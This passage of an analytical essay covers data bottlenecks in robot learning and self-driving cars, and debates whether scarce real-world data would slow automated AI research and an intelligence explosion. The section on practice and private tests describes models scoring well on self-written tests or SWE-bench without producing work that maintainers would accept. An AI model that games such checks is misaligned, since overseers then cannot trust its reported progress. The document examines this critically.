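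Those are big gains from little new data, but a robot that fails more than half the time isn't useful. Generated video can also show a cup passing through a table or a cloth changing shape for no reason, and a robot that learns from such errors will fail in a real kitchen. People supplied the original recordings, the starting image for each video and the instructions. World models seem most promising for giving existing recordings more of the variety that the 2024 study found so valuable, but they can't supply accurate data on forces that nobody measured.

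### Robots that practise by themselves

A robot can also collect data by trying things and recording what happens. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Google had seven robot arms make 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over about four months. By the end, they succeeded in 96% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects. Grasping suits this approach because the robot can tell whether it succeeded by checking if its hand is empty, and after a failed attempt the object is still in the bin to try again.

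A newer system called AutoDex automates the whole data-collection loop for hands with several fingers. According to Pei, it uses 20 cameras to find the object, then picks it up, labels the result and puts everything back, collecting grasps 4.8 times as fast as teleoperation. However, its dataset contains only 3,593 grasps, and most household tasks are much harder to reset, such as cracking eggs, where someone has to supply new eggs and clean up between attempts.

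Robots can already use practice to improve skills they roughly have. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning on real robots speeds up precise tasks after a few hours of data. Its earlier π*0.6 model also learned from experience, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, though people still stepped in to correct mistakes and judged whether attempts had succeeded.

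Robots that collect data by practising in the physical world avoid the sim-to-real gap, but they have to practise in real time and they break things. Software can speed up the search for a good learning algorithm, but it can't speed up physical events such as a towel falling.

### Fleets that learn at work

If a robot does useful work while it collects data, customers pay for the collection. Goldberg favours this approach. He suggests combining learned models with traditional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, to make robots reliable enough to sell for one job. The data from that job can then improve the robot and help it learn similar jobs.

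His main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. The company used the data to move from sorting packages to stacking them, quite a different skill. Physical Intelligence has published a similar account from a partner that packs online orders. The partner reports that its robots became faster and more reliable with each of three generations of Physical Intelligence's model. Neither account gives enough numbers to show how much of the improvement came from data collected on the job.

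Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each work 10 hours a day for 300 days a year. They would record

1,000 × 10 × 300 = 3 million hours

in a year, about six times as much as Generalist had in April 2026. If each robot needed help three times an hour for a minute each time, people would spend 150,000 hours helping, which is the work of about 75 full-time staff. Collecting the same data by teleoperation would take about 1,500.

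Three million hours is 342 years, so this fleet would need almost three centuries to close Goldberg's gap. A fleet of 292,000 robots could do it in one year, and the world's factories already contain more than four million industrial robots.

The main problem is the variety of the data, not the number of hours. Most factory robots repeat the same weld or paint the same door all day, and companies save little of what their sensors record. Our imaginary fleet would also lack variety if all its robots sorted packages. Each would record 3,000 hours in one warehouse, but in the 2024 experiments, around 50 demonstrations in each place were enough. If each demonstration took a minute, a robot would have recorded most of the useful data about that task in its warehouse by the end of its first morning. To keep collecting useful data, the company would have to send its robots to new places and give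 them new jobs, which they might not yet do well enough for anyone to pay.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of whether a fleet can collect its own training data. Google began its project, which became Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo opened a public service without safety drivers in Phoenix in 2020. Driving is in some ways an easy case. The software only has to control the steering and pedals, the car should never touch anything, and people already drive wherever a developer might want data.

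Simulation helped a great deal. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulators, or 750 simulated miles for each real one. Engineers could change the software and replay an old situation overnight to see whether the car handled it better.

Simulated data also filled a gap that more ordinary driving would have left. For *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a model to imitate good drivers, using 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving. The model still got stuck or hit things, partly because good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake. The team then altered the recordings so that the car started slightly out of position, and penalised the model for simulated collisions and leaving the road. The model could then drive a real car on a test track.

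In a 2021 study, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. Nobody could have run this test on a real road. But the other cars mostly followed their recorded paths, whereas real drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

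The company still had to prove itself on roads, which takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how long. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of it covering n miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000).

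A company's self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death for the company to be 95% confident that they had a lower death rate per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, a major change to the software would restart the count.

Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles only in July 2025. It compared less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count sooner, instead of waiting for the full proof. But it expanded slowly, from one group of cities to the next, and began offering motorway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after the Phoenix launch. Its cars also request human advice in unfamiliar situations.

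A safety failure can quickly cut off a company's supply of driverless data. In October 2023, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country. Its simulators and old recordings still worked, but it could no longer collect new driverless data. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business the following year.

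Warehouse robots shouldn't face such long delays, because a dropped parcel rarely hurts anyone. Developers can release a new model, observe its failures for a week and try again. A robot that carries boiling water past a toddler is much more like a car, because a mistake could cause serious injury. The order in which robots learn new skills may therefore depend as much on the harm a mistake would do as on the difficulty of the movement.

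### How soon could robots do household tasks?

In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that during 2027 AI systems would be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

That forecast looks reasonable for the easiest tasks. GEN-1 has already folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, and it can fold a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as its predecessor. Laundry suits current robots unusually well. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, explains that folding a towel doesn't require much force at the wrist, that a camera can check the grip, and that being a centimetre or two off makes no difference. Buttoning a shirt requires much more precision.

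Brooks predicts that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a March 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Both have a commercial interest, because Huang's company makes the chips that train robots and Brooks's current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors. Brooks and Erdil could easily both be right, since a pair of robot arms bolted to a laundry table isn't a humanoid and doesn't have to be profitable.

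Even 99% reliability would be disappointing in a home robot. A robot that did 50 small jobs a day would get one wrong every two days on average, and some of those mistakes would involve glasses or pets. Erdil doesn't expect the full automation of human work to come quickly, and his median date for it is 2040.

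## Would a shortage of real-world data slow AI research itself?

Most of the shortages described so far limit what a trained model can do in a particular field, such as corporate law or folding laundry. AI research is unusual because nearly all of it happens on computers. If AI systems could do this research with the data they already have, they might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that the other shortages would matter much less.

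Tom Davidson thinks this will probably happen. His September 2026 essay for Forethought divides the future into three phases. First, developers scale up today's methods until AI systems match people at AI research. Then the systems improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre (the software intelligence explosion). Finally, they learn thousands of jobs from data about them.

Davidson is less confident about the first phase, the automation of AI research, than his title, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, suggests. He concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay it, because records of research judgement are scarce and RL has so far generalised only to a limited extent. He is mainly optimistic about what happens once AI systems are good researchers.

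He dates the start of the explosion to what he calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020. The systems could still be much worse than people at some parts of the job, but they would make up for it with speed, numbers and constant checking. In practice, people would keep doing the parts with the least data.

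A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised the good objection that a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running has to keep up with the field. If the field changes every month, a system that needs thousands of examples to learn a new judgement will always be behind. So progress might not start accelerating until models learn about as efficiently as people. That would be a problem for Davidson, who expects efficient learning to result from the intelligence explosion. His best answer is probably that cheap experiments can replace some judgement, but they don't help with choices that take months to test.

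### Would a learning algorithm built on digital tasks work elsewhere?

Davidson sees several ways to make AI learn from less data. Researchers could improve training, although he is unsure whether this alone would match human efficiency. They could also rely more on in-context learning, in which a model learns a skill from material in its input without changing its parameters. This already takes far fewer examples than training, and Davidson expects it to improve a lot if models can store their internal representations as they work, instead of only words.

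A system could also turn a little real experience into a lot of synthetic practice. Davidson mentions EfficientZero, a game-playing system from 2021. It beat human testers' average score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, partly by planning inside its own learned model of the game. Finally, automated researchers could search for a completely different kind of learner.

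Davidson expects that a learning algorithm found while working only on code and maths would also work in other fields, because learning algorithms usually transfer even when trained models don't. His examples are AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory.

AI companies could also check for transfer as they go. They could develop an algorithm on coding and maths problems, then see how quickly it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and confusing government IT systems. If it learned some of these slowly, researchers would change the algorithm and try again. Finally, they would test it on a few physical tasks. Davidson thinks this puts the companies in a far stronger position than evolution, which involved no such deliberate testing.

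This argument is strong because it gives researchers something to measure. But it rests on the untested assumption that the *efficiency* will transfer, and the history of the Transformer shows why it might not. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a Transformer to images. When they first trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It roughly matched them with 14 million pictures and did better with 300 million. The algorithm transferred to images, but it needed far more data than the specialised method it replaced.

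Convolutional networks learned from fewer pictures because they have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. A learner developed on code might likewise gain its efficiency from assumptions that suit code but not nursing, such as that mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo.

The savanna example also runs in the opposite direction from Davidson's plan, which is to start with abstract work and move to the physical world. The human brain evolved in the physical world, among a huge variety of problems, and people later used it for abstract work. Davidson's plan may well be possible, but the human brain isn't evidence for it.

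### Practice and private tests

Reed observes that models become good at what they get to practise. One of his examples is a model that beats Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but isn't close to being able to work as a lawyer. A company with no access to real legal work could write its own legal tests, train until the scores went up and mistake the improvement for general ability. His essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

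There is already some evidence of this in software. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real programming problems. A company can therefore raise its model's SWE-bench score without the model writing more code that maintainers would accept. The problem is worse for a skill like winning elections, because a company could write a test for it but would have no way to find out whether models that scored well would win.

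Reed compares a superintelligence leaving its data centre to his own experience of the board game *Twilight Imperium*. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within minutes of meeting real opponents. The comparison works well for planning but less well for learning, because someone who had played many other strategy games would adjust during the first few rounds. Davidson expects AI research to produce that kind of learner. Reed answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether one such learner was better than another.

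Reed's essay mostly concerns fields outside AI. Its main claim is that automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in everything else, which could be true even if AI research advanced quickly. He told Transformer that the need for data would also slow AI research, because the job includes many skills that people learn from experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips inside them. He also expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

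The stronger claim, that a shortage of real-world data would slow AI research itself, is harder to defend because AI companies already have full access to real AI research. If a model writes a faster training program, the company can find out the same day how fast it runs. It doesn't have to simulate the job or persuade a customer to share records of it. Reed is more convincing about slow decisions, such as whether to spend six months and a fifth of the company's chips on a new architecture. A company makes few of these decisions, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

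Reed's argument also depends on the untested assumption that practice on one task will continue to help little with others. He describes his claim that companies lack the necessary data as partly a guess, and concedes that simulation might work. Mercor's results with office tasks suggest at least some transfer between similar jobs.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson himself describes one way that missing human data could hurt AI research in particular. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. The original 2017 paper alone would have taught them much less. If an AI system invents a replacement for the Transformer, there will be no human writing about it for models to learn from.

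A human researcher could become fairly competent at a new method by reading a paper on it and trying it for a few weeks, but a model that needs huge numbers of examples could not. An AI system might therefore match people at today's methods, use that skill to invent better ones, and then fall below human level at using them. Davidson calls the effort needed to fix this the paradigm tax. It would also apply to new programming languages and new ways of organising research, which would make older RL environments less useful.

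When little has been written about a new method, AI systems could write the missing material themselves, producing thousands of explanations and working programs that use the method in different settings. AI research is a good field for this because a program can run the code and measure the result, so many mistakes are easy to catch. But writing and testing the material takes compute, and models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than models also trained on some human text.

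A company could also avoid this loss of productivity by rejecting the new method. Suppose a new architecture would make research 20% faster, but AI models are 30% less productive when they work with it. Research would then run at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times its old speed, so the company would do better to keep the old architecture until it had dealt with the lack of training material on the new one. Davidson points out that steering away from promising ideas also slows progress.

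He expects the tax to disappear once models learn about as efficiently as people. It might later turn into an advantage, because thousands of copies of a model could practise a new technique at once and soon have more experience with it than any person could.

### Can progress keep accelerating?

Davidson argues that the paradigm tax, like the human-quality ceiling, would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress would be slower but could still accelerate. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the added time staying proportional to the length of the step.

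Suppose that without a shortage of data, three equal improvements in research ability would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each taking two thirds as long as the last. The table compares three kinds of handicap and continues the pattern for two more steps.

| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 1.5 times as long | Every step includes a 4-month wait for data | Handicap grows 1.6-fold with each step |
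|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 15.5 |

With a constant 1.5-fold cost, progress accelerates as Davidson says. Even an unlimited number of steps would take only 54 months in total, compared with 36 months without the handicap. (Real progress would hit physical limits long before that.)

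A fixed wait of four months at each step has a quite different effect. Progress still accelerates, but the company can never make more than three improvements a year. Ten steps would take about 75 months instead of 35. Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but in this example they do so by about the tenth step. The company could reduce the delay by collecting data while it does other research, but each step would still take at least four months if it needed data that only the previous step's model could help collect.

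In this example, the underlying research gets 1.5 times faster with each step, so the acceleration continues only if the handicap grows by less than that. A handicap that grows 1.6-fold with each step ends the acceleration.

The paradigm tax on AI research looks closest to Davidson's constant handicap, although it might start small and grow. The first new technique would still resemble methods that people have written about, while the fifth might build on four others that no person has ever used. If there were no handicap on the first step, a 1.5-fold handicap on the second and a twofold handicap after that, the first four steps would take 12, 12, 10.7 and 7.1 months. An outside observer would see no acceleration for the first two years and might wrongly conclude that none was coming.

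Fixed waits are most likely where research depends on feedback from users or new work by experts. If a company needs people to try each new model for four months before it can design the next one, thinking faster won't shorten those four months. But many experiments, including most tests of model architectures, don't need such feedback.

A shortage of real-world data is most likely to be a growing handicap where people have to judge work that is better than their own. In AI research, this is a bigger problem for a five-year research plan than for a training experiment, because a person can rerun the experiment to see whether the loss falls.

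The table also assumes that each step would be shorter than the last if data were unlimited. That depends on the returns to research, and estimates of those returns are too uncertain to confirm the assumption.

### Measuring general progress

AI systems can speed up research only if they can tell which changes are improvements. Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel, who expects automated research to succeed quickly, had skipped this problem. Someone first has to define a score that is hard to cheat, which takes data and well-designed environments. Wu calls this work "most of the game of making AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

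In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist, such as loss on text that a model hasn't seen. He also suggested measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, counting how many open maths problems it can solve, and testing whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could discover general relativity.

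Loss is easy to measure and needs only existing text, but it doesn't reflect most of the gains from RL. Video games are a better test of how efficiently a model learns. People have to keep making new games, since developers could train on the old ones, but this takes far less human work than producing training data. A few hundred small games might be enough for a test, while a training set might need hundreds of thousands of examples. So Wu is right that good measures need data, but they may need so little that it hardly slows research.

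Patel's test of whether an AI could discover general relativity using only text from before 1700 is probably impossible to pass. Einstein relied on nineteenth-century experiments with electricity and light. Astronomers didn't identify the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity accounts for, until 1859. Without those observations, even a brilliant system would have little reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. A cut-off around 1910 would be much fairer. Patel's test unintentionally provides a good example of a discovery that needed new real-world data.

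Patel also replies that improvements in data come mainly from machine-learning researchers, who find better ways to filter or generate text. AI systems that can do AI research could take over that work without becoming experts in law or medicine. His experiment with Jerry Han supports this for pretraining, but Wu's objection applies more to RL, where lawyers and doctors still write many of the tasks and scoring rules.

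METR has tested whether models can design measures themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included open-ended tasks related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check.

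This is good evidence for Wu's side. It seems people still have to decide what an automated researcher should try to improve. That might not require many people, since one good evaluation can guide thousands of experiments.

### How much has AI research sped up?

The best evidence about the current pace of AI research comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They examined internal records and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

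Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

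Some of the apparent speed-up may reflect Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's baseline for Anthropic may have been too low, or other companies' models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

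Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could be particularly relevant to whether data is slowing research down.

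Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this project, argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as productive. Suppose extra training compute and better software normally contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the figure at roughly 10 times, after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, although METR treats this as very loose evidence.

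The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the same speed-up would take 3³ = 27 times as much labour, more than double what the staff reported. Either compute accounts for a smaller share, or AI has sped up research by less than METR thinks.

Davidson's rough calculation for AI-human parity gives almost the same numbers as Cotra's. He expects research labour to be about ten times larger at parity and overall progress to be about twice as fast. This agreement isn't good evidence that Anthropic has nearly reached parity, because it comes partly from a shared assumption that labour and compute are about equally important. METR's evidence also mainly concerns AI helping people do research, which doesn't show how well the systems would do without them.

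METR's estimate doesn't measure how much of the faster progress depends on people supplying data. Anthropic could still use new human data throughout the period, so the doubling isn't evidence that research would speed up without it. The doubling does show that progress on tasks with clear results accelerated despite any shortage of data. Progress on more open-ended work could have been slower, and the benchmark index would not show it.

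These results helped to change Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026, Transformer quoted him as expecting models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and experts in every field by 2030. Patel says AI's rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change, since AI research also has many results that are easy to check. He also mentions months of debating the question with others.

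He also points to growing use of AI inside the companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, not the quality of the results.

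Patel still thinks today's models are worse than people at almost everything, including jobs such as video editing. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. But many of the gains between those models came with new human data, including feedback on answers and examples of professional work. To repeat that progress in a year, people would have to supply such data much faster, or algorithms would have to need much less of it.

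### Do robots matter to the acceleration?

In Davidson's scenario, the intelligence explosion comes from AI systems improving software on chips that people have already installed. General-purpose robots arrive later and contribute nothing to it. Waymo's experience fits this order. Its cars took years to spread from city to city, but that didn't stop other researchers from developing better learning algorithms.

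Robots could become important if a shortage of chips held research back. Ho and Whitfill's guess about compute implies that ten times as much research labour on the same chips would raise the total research input by a factor of only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, while ten times as much of both would raise it tenfold. They also consider the stricter possibility that neither input can replace the other. In that case, extra researchers would soon add almost nothing, and research could speed up only as fast as companies got more chips.

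Davidson accepts that if many new algorithms work well only in larger training runs, this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. He reasonably classes this as a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck. But the remedy is more chips, and producing them faster might require robots that have learned from data about factory work. A shortage of such data could then slow AI research indirectly.

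Robots probably wouldn't matter much in the first year or two of the acceleration. A chip factory takes years to build, and people can already do the work, perhaps with AI systems planning it and directing them. Robots would matter more if the acceleration continued for many years and there were too few skilled workers to build factories quickly.

Robots could also be used to test a learning algorithm. A company that believed it had found a general one could try it on a few dozen robots doing unfamiliar jobs, far fewer than the enormous fleet needed to collect training data for every household task.

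### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Besides experiments on data like Patel and Han's, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposed randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute to see how it affects what they discover. This would be awkward with human researchers, who have different skills and would resent a small budget. It would be easier with AI agents, because a company can give identical copies the same problem and vary only the number of chips.

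Testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale would still take as much compute as a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that experiments will completely settle the debate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version thought it would be more useful to study the obstacles to automating real tasks, such as poor generalisation and weak continual learning.

Davidson's claim about transfer is one of the easier ones to test. One team could develop a more efficient learning algorithm using only code and maths, while another kept a hidden set of tasks from accounting software, customer service and robot control. Suppose the algorithm needed a tenth of the usual number of examples for code. If it also needed about a tenth for the hidden tasks, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If it needed two thirds for them, Reed would have good reason to say the researchers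 had optimised for their own tests.

Researchers could estimate the paradigm tax by removing every document about a well-known technique, such as mixture-of-experts models, from a model's training data. They would then give the model only the original papers and ask it to improve the technique. Comparing it with a model trained on the full dataset would show how much the tutorials and example programs help. Training two capable models for this would be expensive, but smaller ones would give a first indication.

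In the most direct experiment, an AI company would give two groups of automated researchers the same models and chips, but let only one group use new human data, such as expert work and user feedback. After six months, the company could compare the two groups' learning algorithms on tasks that neither group had seen. Repeating this for several generations of models would show whether the group without new data stayed the same distance behind or fell further behind each time.
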